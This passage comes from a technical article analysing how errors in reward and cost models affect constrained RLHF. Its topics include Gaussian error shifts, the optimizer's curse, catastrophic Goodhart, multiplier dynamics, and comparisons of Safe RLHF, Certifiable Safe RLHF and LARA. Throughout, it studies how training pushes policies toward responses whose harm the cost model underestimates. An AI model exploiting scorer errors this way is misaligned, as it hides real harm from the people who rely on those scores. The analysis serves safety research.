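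If the errors are Gaussian, the combined score wrongly ranks the refusal first 24% of the time. A correlation of +0.5 between the errors lowers this to 16%, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 28%. An equally helpful response with a weighted cost gap of only 0.5 points would have an advantage of 5.5 points, nearly eight standard deviations, so errors of the same size would almost never reverse the ranking.

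The small advantage comes from a conflict between objectives, so better scoring models would make the ranking more reliable but wouldn't widen the gap. Training can also produce such small gaps. In the serial-killer example, the multiplier that satisfied a limit of zero was 0.75, which gave the plan and the refusal the same combined score.

The two responses to a contested prompt differ by only 0.5 points in true combined score, but they are far apart in both reward and cost. With λ = 2, a weighted cost gap of 5.5 means that one response is 2.75 points more harmful than the other. Ranking errors on contested prompts can therefore change the policy's average cost a lot while barely changing its combined score.

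### What training does to the errors

Training makes responses with a positive a − λb more likely, and a simple model shows how far this shifts the average errors. Assume that r, c, a and b are jointly Gaussian over the reference policy's responses to a prompt, and write ŝ for the learned combined score r̂ − λĉ, with mean m and variance V. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(ŝ/β) and rescales, so the new density of ŝ is proportional to

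exp(−(ŝ − m)²/(2V) + ŝ/β)

Completing the square shows that this is a Gaussian with the same variance and a mean of m + V/β. Any other quantity z that is jointly Gaussian with ŝ splits into a part proportional to ŝ, with slope Cov(z,ŝ)/V, and a remainder independent of ŝ. The reweighting depends only on ŝ, so it doesn't affect the remainder. The mean of z therefore moves by the slope times V/β:

shift in the mean of z = Cov(z, r̂ − λĉ)/β

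Now assume that the errors are independent of the true values, though not necessarily of each other. Setting z to a, then to b, gives the average errors under the trained policy:

- The learned reward is too high by (Var(a) − λCov(a,b))/β.
- The learned cost is too low by (λVar(b) − Cov(a,b))/β.
- The learned difference is too high by Var(a − λb)/β, which is the first amount plus λ times the second.

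With unit variances, λ = 2 and β = 1, the results are:

| Correlation of a and b | Reward too high by | Cost too low by | Difference too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| +0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

In the last row, training favors responses with a low b. These tend to have a low a too, which exactly offsets the pull toward a high a, so the learned reward is accurate on average. But the learned cost is still 1.5 points too low, and the constraint depends on cost alone. Going from no correlation to +0.5 reduces the error in the difference by 40% but the error in the cost by only 25%.

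Whether these errors are serious depends on how much the true scores vary. Suppose r and c each have a variance of 4 and are uncorrelated. With λ = 2, the true combined score has a variance of 4 + 4 × 4 = 20, against 5 for uncorrelated errors, so 80% of the learned gain is real. The contested-prompt problem appears across a whole distribution of responses when helpful responses tend to be harmful. With a correlation of 0.8 between r and c, the true variance falls to 7.2 and the real share to 59%.

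In this model, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is V/(2β²), so the learned score rises by √(2V × KL). Under assumptions about the tails of the reward, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds reward gains by the same square root of the KL divergence, and notes that a reward model's overestimates can reduce the true gain. In the Gaussian model with independent errors, the true combined score rises by Var(r − λc)/β whether or not there are errors. But the errors push the policy further from the reference policy, which adds Var(a − λb)/(2β) to the KL penalty.

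Latham and Moharrami bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best permitted one. For small reward errors, their bound contains a similar quadratic term, ε_r²/(2β). Cost errors enter linearly, multiplied by an upper limit on λ. Halving both errors therefore cuts the reward term to a quarter but the cost term only to half. A small reward error moves the policy away from a maximum, where the objective is nearly flat, whereas a cost error moves the boundary between permitted and forbidden policies.

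In Safe RLHF, the effective KL coefficient is β(1 + λ)/2, which grows with the multiplier λ. If the errors are uncorrelated, the learned cost is then too low by 2λ/(1 + λ) times Var(b)/β. This underestimate approaches 2Var(b)/β as λ grows, instead of increasing without limit.

These figures all assume that the variances stay the same as the policy moves. Latham and Moharrami show that, for any distribution of responses, raising λ lowers the policy's average cost at a rate equal to the cost's variance under the current policy, divided by β. That variance usually shrinks once a real policy settles on a few responses, so the Gaussian formula is unreliable under strong optimization. With β = 0.1, it predicts that the learned difference will be 50 points too high in the uncorrelated case, which may be more than the scoring models' whole range.

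A different limit applies when all errors fall within an interval of width M. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that training can then change the average error by at most M√(KL/2). If a and b can each range from −2 to 2 and λ = 2, the combined error has a width of 4 + 2 × 4 = 12, so a KL divergence of 0.5 can add at most 6 points of error. At a divergence of 2 the bound reaches 12, but the average error can't change by more than the width anyway, so the bound adds no information from that point on.

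### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate, on average.

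Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment but don't remove it. When neighboring true values are one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.54. When they are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

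The disappointment also grows with the number of options, from about 2.0 standard deviations with 30 equally good options to 3.2 with 1,000. This applies to best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and a scoring model picks one. With unit errors, no correlation and λ = 2, the combined error has a standard deviation of 2.24. The best-scoring of three equally good responses then scores 1.90 points too high on average. Its estimated reward is 0.38 too high and its estimated cost is 0.76 too low, the same one-to-two ratio as in the trained policy.

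The standard remedy is to pull uncertain estimates toward an average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper published a year later both did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In the Gaussian model with independent errors, the correction multiplies each score's distance from the mean by Var(r − λc)/V. This removes the expected overestimate of the selected response, but the factor is the same for every response, so the ranking doesn't change. For a trained policy, the correction is equivalent to a larger β. It can change which response ranks first only if some responses are known to have larger errors than others.

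### A decline the Gaussian model can't produce

If the errors are Gaussian and independent of the true values, stronger optimization is partly wasted but not harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this for a single reward. Optimization pressure divides between the true reward and the noise in proportion to their variances, so the true reward should keep rising with the learned reward.

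Their experiments contradicted this prediction. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments. When they optimized policies against the smaller models, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or something other than noise was responsible. They considered the second explanation more likely and attributed most of the decline to responses unlike the reward model's training data.

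The Gaussian model could fail because extreme errors are more common than a Gaussian allows, or because errors depend on the true values.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If ŝ has such a tail, the average of exp(ŝ/β) is infinite for every β, so the closed-form policy doesn't exist. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

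Their construction starts from the reference policy and raises the total probability of responses scoring above t to about c/t, for some constant c. This adds about c points or more to the average score, however large t is. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of those responses increased. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t increases.

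The table shows this calculation for c = 10. Under the reference policy, the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the other case.

| t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Each change adds about 15 points to the average score in the heavy-tailed case and 10 in the exponential one. In the last row, the heavy-tailed gain incurs almost no penalty, so raising β would hardly discourage it. The policy departs from the reference policy's behavior in only one response in 100,000. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy's true quality has barely changed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure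 once it becomes a target.

They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then true quality under the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. The same contrast between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors appears without a KL penalty, under slightly stronger assumptions, when one keeps only the responses that score above a rising threshold.

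Subtracting a cost adds another way for the upper tail of the combined error, a − λb, to become heavy. This error is large when a is very high or b is very low, so for any λ above zero, a heavy upper tail in a or a heavy lower tail in b is enough. In the lower tail of b, harmful responses look extremely safe, and the policy can favor them. Extreme overestimates of harm don't cause this problem, because they lower the combined score and the policy avoids those responses.

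Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but that clipping scores can cause harm when the true values are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. Setting a floor on the learned cost is probably less risky, because developers rarely need to know which of two harmless responses is more harmless.

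### Evidence from real reward models

A language model with a length limit can write only finitely many responses, so their scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In practice, it matters whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model.

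The Pythia model's scores on random tokens were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores on the Llama text. The distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, although two heavy tails could in principle cancel.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the Llama model's text, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points, so the KL penalty works well here. But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and neither of the two models was a cost model.

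Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To find out what heavy tails would do, they raised the size of each training reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This preserves every ranking, so a test of ranking accuracy couldn't detect the change. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under a KL penalty and scored its responses with a stronger reward model. With the altered rewards, the scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept rising.

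In a second experiment, they trained a policy to find token sequences, including meaningless ones, that an unaltered reward model scored highly. Under the KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's score again rose and then fell. The reward model received the response without the prompt, which made exploitation easier than usual. Still, the result shows that scores can look light-tailed on ordinary text but behave differently on the text that optimization finds. In both experiments, the decline disappeared when Zhang and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a Rényi penalty, which more heavily penalizes making a rare response much more likely.

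### Errors that depend on the true values

Because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true quality explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. They describe a scoring model that is right on average at every level of true quality but makes errors only on mediocre responses. For example, true quality might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and occur only when quality is between −1 and 1. A response with a true quality of 10 is then far rarer than a mediocre response that scores 10 because of a large error, so nearly all responses above a high score threshold are mediocre, and raising the threshold further doesn't change this.

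Heavy tails and dependence together can be worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example of the strong form in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the true value is small. Selecting for a high score then drives the true value toward its minimum.

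Majka and El-Mhamdi also extend the Gaussian case to dependent errors. Write s for the true combined score r − λc and e for the error a − λb. For very high learned scores, the true score rises by this fraction of the learned one:

(Var(s) + Cov(s,e)) / (Var(s) + Var(e) + 2Cov(s,e))

The closed-form policy gives the same fraction. This fraction is always positive if the true score varies more than the error, which is the case they study. If the error varies more and tends to be high where the true score is low, the fraction can be negative, in which case optimization lowers the true score even though every distribution is Gaussian.

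A cost model that compresses large differences can produce this result. In the earlier example of randomly reversed labels, a true cost gap of 6 shrank to 1.38. Suppose, then, that the learned cost is a quarter of the true cost and the reward model is perfect. Let r and c have unit variances and a correlation of 0.9, so helpful responses are usually harmful, and let λ = 2 and β = 1. The policy trains on r − 0.5c. Its true reward rises by 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 and its true cost by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, but its learned cost rises by only 0.1. The learned combined score rises by 0.55 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.35, while the true combined score falls by 2 × 0.4 − 0.55 = 0.25.

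## How cost-model error changes the multiplier and the constraint

The calculations so far held λ fixed. In Safe RLHF, λ depends on the average learned cost, so an error in the cost model changes both the scores of individual responses and the weight that training puts on cost.

### How Safe RLHF learns the multiplier

Between PPO updates of the policy, Dai and colleagues adjust λ by this rule:

log λ_new = log λ + α · λ · (C̄ − τ)

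C̄ is a moving average of the cost model's outputs on the policy's responses, and α is a step size, 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 in the next two. The moving average is less noisy than the average over a single batch, but it lags behind the policy because it includes responses from earlier versions. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ above zero.

The factor of λ on the right-hand side makes λ rise faster than it falls. Suppose λ starts at 1 and α is 0.01. If the average cost stays 2 points above the limit, λ doubles in about 25 steps, and the next doubling takes only about 12. If the average cost stays 2 points below the limit, λ takes about 50 steps to halve. A cost model that overrates the harm of every response can therefore make λ keep growing at an increasing rate, because the policy can't bring the learned cost down to the limit.

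Dividing the combined score by 1 + λ gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). The cost's share is 50% at λ = 1, 67% at λ = 2, 90% at λ = 9 and 95% at λ = 18, so an error that halves λ from 2 to 1 changes the balance much more than one that halves it from 18 to 9.

The true cost c doesn't appear in any of these updates.

### Adaptive and fixed weights in practice

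Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive λ with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged each policy's responses against those of Alpaca-7B, the model training started from. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but improved the policy less than the adaptive λ did.

In theory, the adaptive method shouldn't beat the best fixed weight. If λ settles at some value, training with that value from the start has the same optimum. The advantage could come from the path λ took during training, or the grid of fixed weights could have skipped the best value, such as 1.4. The comparison didn't vary the cost model's accuracy, so it can't show whether adapting λ makes training more robust to cost-model errors.

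The human labels are stronger evidence that the whole procedure works. Harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and in human comparisons the final policy's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer its responses to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

The improvement can't be attributed to the adaptive λ alone, because each round also used new labels and new scoring models, and the later rounds added red-teaming prompts. The cost limit was also tighter after the first round. A limit of −3 leaves a margin for error, since if the cost model underestimated the average cost of a policy at that limit by 2 points, the true average would still be −1.

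### How noise in the cost lowers the multiplier

We can calculate how noise in the cost model changes λ using the Gaussian model, in which training shifts the mean of any quantity z by Cov(z, r̂ − λĉ)/β. Let β = 1 and τ = 0, and suppose that the reward model is perfect. Suppose also that the reference policy's average cost is 1, the true cost has variance 1, and its covariance with the true reward is 1, so more helpful responses tend to be more harmful.

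With a perfect cost model, the trained policy's average cost is

1 + Cov(c, r − λc) = 1 + 1 − λ = 2 − λ

The constraint is met at λ = 2, where the true cost is 0.

If the learned cost is the true cost plus an independent error b with mean zero and variance 1, its variance is 2 and its average under the trained policy is 1 + 1 − 2λ. This average reaches zero at λ = 1, which satisfies the constraint exactly. But the average true cost is still 2 − λ, which equals 1 at that λ, the same as before training.

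Part of the fall in the learned cost comes from responses whose cost the model underestimates, so λ settles at half its correct value of 2. If λ had been held at 2, the same noisy cost model would have produced a true cost of 0 and a learned cost of −2.

| Variance of the cost error | λ | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
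| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

A policy trained only on reward would have a true cost of 2. If the cost model's error has variance v, the constrained policy's true cost is 2v/(1 + v). As v grows, λ approaches zero and the constrained policy approaches the reward-only one, but the constrained policy's learned cost stays at 0.

The noisier cost model also makes the policy more helpful, because lowering λ from 2 to 1 raises the average true reward by 1 point. If developers trained a policy with each cost model and kept the cost model whose policy earned more reward at the same learned cost, they would choose the worse cost model.

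Stronger optimization makes this worse. With β = 0.1 and an error variance of 1, λ falls from its correct value of 1.1 to 0.55, and the true cost reaches 5.5. That last figure is unreliable because variances would change over such a large shift, but the same mechanism would still raise the true cost.

Errors in the reward model matter here only if they are correlated with the learned cost. If the errors a and b have a covariance of 0.5, λ rises from 1 to 1.25 and the true cost falls to 0.75. If the covariance is −0.5, meaning that responses that look too helpful also tend to look too harmless, λ is 0.75 and the true cost is 1.25.

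A scale error in the learned cost does no harm here, because the limit is zero and λ adapts. If the learned cost is a quarter of the true cost, with no noise, λ settles at 8 and the true cost is 0. With a fixed weight of 2, the true cost would be 1.5.

### Bounding the damage

Latham and Moharrami bound the damage from any pattern of errors that satisfies |r̂ − r| ≤ ε_r and |ĉ − c| ≤ ε_c, with known ε_r and ε_c, for every prompt and response, including the responses that training makes more likely. Their constraint sets a minimum for the welfare of a protected group, so the cost in the notation used here is negative welfare.

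The dual value is the best achievable value of the Lagrangian for a given λ. Together, these errors change it by at most ε_r + λε_c. Training adjusts λ to minimize the dual value.

The dual value can be nearly correct even when λ has a large error. The slope of the dual value is the limit minus the policy's average cost, and λ settles where this slope is zero. Errors change the slope by mis-scoring the policy's responses, which contributes at most ε_c, and by changing the policy itself. The bound on this second effect is proportional to 1/β, so when optimization is strong (small β), small errors can change λ a lot.

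The guarantee on the constraint doesn't need λ to be right. If a policy's learned cost is at most τ, its true cost is at most τ + ε_c. A finite number of updates leaves some learned violation too, so the full bound is

violation ≤ ε_c + L̂R/(T + 1)

T is the number of updates to λ, R is an upper limit on λ, and L̂ bounds how fast the average learned cost can change as λ changes. If the learned costs for each prompt span 4 points and β = 0.5, L̂ is 4²/(4 × 0.5) = 8. With R = 5 and T = 1,000, the optimization term is 0.04.

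R has to be large enough to include the λ that solves the learned problem. To find such an R, Latham and Moharrami take a policy whose learned cost is below the limit and divide its loss in the objective, compared with the unconstrained optimum, by its margin below the limit. A loss of 5 points and a margin of 1 give R = 5. If the best available margin were 0.1 for the same loss, R would be 50.

The last bound concerns the objective, which is the true reward minus the KL penalty. Compared with the best policy that satisfies the true constraint, the learned policy loses at most

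min(2ε_r, ε_r²/(2β)) + Rε_c

The reward term is small because the best policy can gain from the reward error only by differing from the learned policy, and every difference adds a KL term weighted by β. Balancing the two leaves at most ε_r²/(2β). The cost term arises because the cost model may overestimate the cost of the best permitted policy by ε_c and so exclude that policy, and each point of cost is worth up to R points of reward.

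With ε_r = ε_c = 0.1, β = 0.5 and R = 5, the reward term is 0.01 and the cost term is 0.5. The cost term makes up 98% of the bound even though the two models are equally accurate.

A policy that violates the constraint may have a higher objective than any policy that satisfies it, and can therefore do well on this second bound. For this reason, the second bound is informative only when read with the first.

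### Tightening the limit

To guarantee that the policy satisfies the true constraint, Latham and Moharrami lower the limit on learned cost to τ − ε_c. A policy that meets this limit has a true cost of at most τ, even if the cost model underestimates that cost by the full ε_c.

Tightening the limit raises the cost term from Rε_c to 2Rε_c. One ε_c covers the possibility that the cost model overestimates the cost of the best permitted policy, and the other is the amount by which the limit is tightened. R also grows, because the tighter limit leaves less slack. In the example, the slack shrinks from 1 to 0.9, so R rises from 5 to about 5.6 and the cost term from 0.5 to 1.1.

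If no policy has a learned cost below the tightened limit, the algorithm stops without returning a policy. This can't happen if some policy's true cost is more than 2ε_c below the original limit. If the algorithm doesn't stop, it bisects a range of λ, always keeping an upper end whose policy meets the limit. In this example, 20 halvings reduce the optimization error to about 0.0002.

The margin has to cover the largest error the policy could exploit, not just the current policy's average error. In the Gaussian example with an error variance of 1, the learned cost was 0 and the true cost was 1. If developers discover this gap by collecting human labels and lower the limit by 1, λ rises to 1.5, the learned cost falls to −1, and the true cost falls to 0.5. The gap grows to 1.5 because a larger λ makes the policy favor underestimated costs more strongly. To reach a true cost of 0, developers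 have to lower the limit by 2, twice the gap they first measured.

### When the bound is uninformative

Besides linear scores with known features, the theory requires exact averages over prompts and responses and the exact closed-form policy for each λ. Latham and Moharrami note that these calculations can be practical for a small set of candidate responses, but that exactness is a substantial assumption for open-ended text. The guarantee covers only the average over a fixed distribution of prompts, so the policy can still give harmful responses to individual prompts, and the guarantee doesn't apply if the distribution changes.

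In simulations with 100 prompts, 10 responses per prompt, and known, linear true scores, the constraint violation and the loss in the objective both fell to near zero as the number of comparisons grew to 3,000.

Their test on real preferences used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from the Safe RLHF team with about 74,000 training examples. The policy maximized safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness, which reverses the usual roles. A fixed encoder turned each prompt and response into a unit vector of 768 numbers, and two linear models learned safety and helpfulness from the annotators' choices. For each prompt, the policy divided its probability between only the two responses in the dataset. The constraint required it to close at least 70% of the gap in learned helpfulness between the reference policy and always choosing the more helpful response.

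On the training data, the shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006, and the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. On about 7,000 test examples, the shortfall was zero. But the learned models supplied all these scores and the threshold. The test shows that the algorithm can find a suitable λ for the learned models, but Latham and Moharrami say that the scores don't measure true welfare.

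The bound can't fill this gap. It depends on B, an upper limit on the length of the true parameter vector, and the larger of the two fitted vectors had a length of about 116. If B is 116, two responses could differ in score by as much as 232, and comparing them would provide almost no information. The bound has to allow for this, and divides by

γ_B = 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)) ≈ e^(−232) ≈ 10^(−101)

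Overcoming such a small divisor would take more than 10^200 comparisons. A sharper version in the paper's appendix would still need more than 10^100. Latham and Moharrami cap the error at 2B, since true and learned scores both lie between −B and B, so the bound becomes ε_c = 232. A guarantee that helpfulness is at most 232 points below a threshold of −0.65 is useless when the reference policy was only 0.24 below it.

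The same B makes the simplest theoretical step size, β/B², about 0.00002 at their β of 0.3. A thousand such steps would have raised λ by at most about 0.005, so they used much larger steps, which their theorem doesn't cover. These figures don't show that the learned scores were wrong by hundreds of points. Real gaps in the data were probably much smaller than 232, but the worst-case argument doesn't take them into account.

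### A fixed penalty for violations

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is above the limit:

maximize E[r̂] − λ · max(E[ĉ] − τ, 0) − β E[D_KL]

In the paper's main training setup, the multiplier λ is 20. Training penalizes the learned cost with this weight when the batch's average learned cost exceeds the limit, and ignores cost otherwise.

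One paper proves, leaving out the KL term, that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. The proof assumes that the best permitted policy has a non-negative expected reward. Without that assumption, breaking the limit could gain up to 2R_max, so λ has to be at least 2R_max/ε. Under this second bound, if rewards ran from −10 to 10, a λ of 20 would allow a violation of up to 1, which is the whole range of the paper's cost score.

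The guarantee applies to the learned cost. In the Gaussian example with a noisy cost model, the constrained problem has a λ of 1. For any fixed penalty above 1, the best policy is the same one that the adaptive λ finds, with a learned cost of 0 and a true cost of 1. A larger penalty enforces the learned constraint more firmly but doesn't reduce the constraint's error.

Pandit and colleagues also changed the cost model. They trained a classifier on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, and used its estimated probability that a response is unsafe as the cost. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained policies with all four combinations and tested them on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. Human evaluators and WildGuard, an independent safety classifier, judged the responses.

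| Cost model | Objective | Safe (human) | Safe and helpful (human) | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive λ | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New classifier | Adaptive λ | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Replacing the cost model helped slightly more than replacing the objective, and doing both helped much more than expected from the separate gains. The agreement with WildGuard makes it unlikely that the evaluators simply favored the new method. However, with 200 prompts, the 10.5-point gain from the penalty alone is only about two standard errors.

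Since both objectives have the same optimum when the penalty is large enough, the gain from the penalty probably comes from how training behaves. Batch averages fluctuate, and each time one exceeds the limit, a heavy penalty pushes the policy well inside it, which would act like a tighter limit. The results for other values of λ fit this explanation. At the exact optimum, raising an already sufficient penalty would change nothing, but with λ = 30, all responses in the test scored as safe on the new cost model, and many lost much of their helpfulness score.

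The case against the original cost model is less clear. Pandit and colleagues argue that comparisons between two safe responses can push the cost of the slightly less safe one above zero, because the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of labels. In their example, five responses are enough for this to happen, but they hold the safer response's cost at −0.9. If both costs can move, lowering both while keeping them apart can reduce the loss further, so the comparisons and the labels don't conflict.

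They also tested the original cost model on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF data. It labeled all 534 unsafe responses as unsafe, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 58%. Its accuracy in the tests by Dai and colleagues was 85% to 96%. A shifted zero point or a different cutoff would produce this pattern. A new classifier trained on the same data made 30 errors.

The policy trained with the original cost model and an adaptive λ gave unsafe responses to 43% of the JailbreakBench prompts, even though overrating harm makes the constraint too strict and should make the policy overcautious. The cost model's errors on ordinary examples therefore poorly predict how the policy handles prompts designed to elicit unsafe responses.

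Pandit and colleagues analyze errors in r̂ and ĉ when the method selects among sampled responses instead of training a policy. Each response scores r̂ − λ · max(ĉ − τ, 0). Once a response's learned cost is below the limit τ, lowering it further doesn't raise the score, so selection can't favor a response for having an extremely low learned cost. The penalty still amplifies errors near and above the limit. If both models have a mean squared error of at most ε under the reference policy, the mean squared error of the combined score can reach (1 + λ)²ε, or 441ε at λ = 20. Their bound on the resulting loss is tighter when the method samples responses in proportion to an exponential of the score than when it always picks the top response.

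### Calibrating the weight at inference time

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leaves the language model unchanged. Developers sample 20 responses to each of 2,000 calibration prompts and score them with the reward and cost models. They use these scores to compute how the average cost under the closed-form policy would change with λ. This average can only fall as λ rises, so a binary search finds the λ that meets the limit. For each new prompt, LARA samples 20 responses and returns the one with the highest r̂ − λĉ.

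The paper proves that the estimated λ approaches its ideal value as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. It treats the two scoring models as fixed, so this value is ideal for the learned cost. In the Gaussian example, more calibration data would bring the estimate closer to 1, although the true constraint requires 2.

Even as a bound on sampling error, the theorem is very loose. Suppose all rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β = 1, and the search covers λ from 0 to 1. With 20 responses per prompt, one term of the bound on the error in average cost is about 346, although two average costs can't differ by more than 2.

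In practice, LARA chooses λ with a bootstrap. It resamples the calibration data 10,000 times, recalculates λ each time, and takes the 97.5th percentile. This allows for an unlucky sample of prompts. A higher λ also offsets some underestimation of harm, but the size of the increase depends on how much λ varies between samples, not on how wrong the cost model is. The bootstrap can't detect a mistake that every sample contains.

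The paper's results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model show how sensitive λ can be to the limit:

| Limit τ | λ | Average learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

An offset in the cost acts like a change in the limit, so a cost model that added 0.25 to every score would raise λ by 0.2 at a limit of −3.50. At −4.25, it would raise λ by nearly 16, and the policy would almost ignore helpfulness. This steep rise in λ also means that a safety margin can greatly reduce reward. If ε_c were 0.25 at a limit of −4.25, the limit would tighten to −4.50, and Latham and Moharrami's cost term, 2λε_c, would be about 8.7 points of reward, if their assumptions held for these models. A margin of 0.75 would leave no solution.

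The evidence that LARA reduces harm depends on which models score the responses. When the Safe RLHF team's reward and cost models scored responses to 1,024 test prompts, choosing the best of 20 responses with λ = 0 produced very harmful results, while the calibrated λ of about 0.6 produced a much better balance. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same methods, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores barely differed across λ = 0, 0.6 and 2.

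The paper attributes this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the two scoring models. A judge that mostly rates overall quality would miss a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. But this is probably not the whole explanation, because the same judge did rate responses as more harmless at higher λ when the reward and cost guided generation token by token. Selecting for a low learned cost may instead have mostly found responses that cost models score as safe, whether or not they are. The evaluating cost model could share the errors of the one LARA used, since they were trained on similar data. Only human labels on the selected responses would distinguish the two explanations.

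## Where the policy exploits errors in the two models

The Gaussian calculations describe errors only by their averages and variances. In practice, the policy learns to use particular kinds of wording that one or both models score incorrectly, and the multiplier λ affects which kinds it learns.

### Conflict is not uncertainty

The reward model and the cost model measure different things, so a high reward alongside a high cost doesn't suggest that either score is wrong. The usual sign of uncertainty is ensemble disagreement, the spread of scores among several models trained to predict the same quantity. Suppose developers train three models of each kind and score two responses:

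| Response | Three reward models | Three cost models |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed criminal plan | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 |
| Drug advice written in slang | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | −2.0, 0.5, 3.0 |

All six models agree that the plan does what the user asked and that it is harmful. These objectives conflict, so developers have to decide how much helpfulness to give up to avoid the harm. For the drug advice, the cost models differ by up to 5 points, so at least two of them must be wrong, and more labels on slang would help. Agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, because models trained on the same labels can share a mistake, so ensembles are a limited remedy.

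A penalty on conflict would also miss the responses that the policy exploits. Training favors responses with a high r̂ and a low ĉ, and these scores don't conflict. A response that is both helpful and harmful can get such scores only if the cost model underestimates its harm.

### Four explanations for a good score

Suppose a user asks how to clean a stained sink, and four possible responses all have a learned reward of 4 and a learned cost of −2. With λ = 1, each has a combined score of 6, but their true values could be very different:

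| Case | Example | True reward | True cost | True combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores right | Safe advice that works | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Reward overstated | Safe, confident advice that doesn't work | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Harm missed | A mixture that works but gives off toxic gas | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Both wrong | A toxic mixture that doesn't work | 1 | 2 | −1 |

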